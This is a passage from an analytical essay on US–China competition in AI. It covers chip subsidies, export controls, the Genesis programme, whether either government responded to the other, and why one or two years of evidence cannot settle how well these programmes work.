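The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments, including those of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. These subsidies offset the cost of the chips' higher energy use, but they can't make up for the months that engineers spend rewriting software or increase the number of chips a factory produces.

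The American government took away some of Anthropic's customers, but the company found others. After the Chinese government steered a developer towards weaker equipment, that developer's next model came out late. One case from each country isn't much evidence, but pressure on the chips, data or staff that researchers depend on should generally slow progress at the frontier more than pressure on sales.

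### Whether either government has reacted to the other

American officials often explain their programmes by pointing to China. When he signed the Accord, Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS. His order on Genesis also describes a race for global dominance. But he hasn't tied either to a particular Chinese programme, and the same language would help him win support in Congress for almost any technology policy.

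There is no clear public sign that China has changed its plans because of Genesis. "AI Plus", its main national plan for spreading AI through science, industry and government, came out in August 2025, three months before Trump's order. China set up its latest state fund for the chip industry, worth about $47.5 billion, in May 2024. LineShine topped the supercomputer ranking seven months after Genesis began, but a machine of that size takes much longer to plan and build. These look like separate programmes with similar aims, and they would probably have gone ahead anyway.

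The two governments have reacted to each other much more visibly over chips. The export controls gave China a strong reason to replace American technology. Huawei's progress then gave American officials a reason to relax the controls, since they wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on Nvidia. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that this had contributed to their campaign against the H20. His remarks may have changed Chinese policy more than Genesis did in its first year.

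This reaction lowered Chinese computing power in the short run, whereas the race models mostly assume that a rival responds by speeding up. It could still raise Chinese computing power later. The American controls have slowed Chinese developers but also helped create a guaranteed market for Huawei, so they may speed up Chinese development in the long run.

### What one or two years of observation can't show

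A year is too short to tell a programme with a slow start from one that will stay slow. Suppose one project breaks even in month 36, as in the earlier slow-first example, while another starts just as slowly but never exceeds 0.9 times the normal pace, so it never breaks even. After a year, an outside observer would see the same missed deadlines in both. DeepSeek's delay in 2025 is consistent with Chinese chips causing either a temporary or a lasting slowdown.

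Genesis faces the same problem with its results. Most of its projects began in July 2026 or later. If they resemble earlier civilian research, their clearest effects on productivity will appear in the mid-2030s. A few good discoveries in 2027 would be weak evidence that the programme works, because scientists outside it now use the same AI models and will make discoveries too. The department could learn more by comparing the 297 funded teams with rejected applicants of similar quality, and it should have enough of these because it received thousands of applications.

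The lack of a visible Chinese reaction to Genesis may also be temporary, as Stalin's lack of urgency about the Manhattan Project was. Any Chinese response might appear first in a budget or a five-year plan. Chinese leaders may see little need to respond to a programme that mostly buys access to existing models, but they would have more reason to react to a merged American laboratory.

All of this evidence comes from programmes that governments have chosen to announce. The Pentagon already uses several companies' models on classified systems, and Chinese military research is even harder to observe. Either state could have a secret project with no visible results yet. A very large project would need data centres and power that satellite images or suppliers could reveal, but a small team with access to a company's best unreleased model would not need such facilities.
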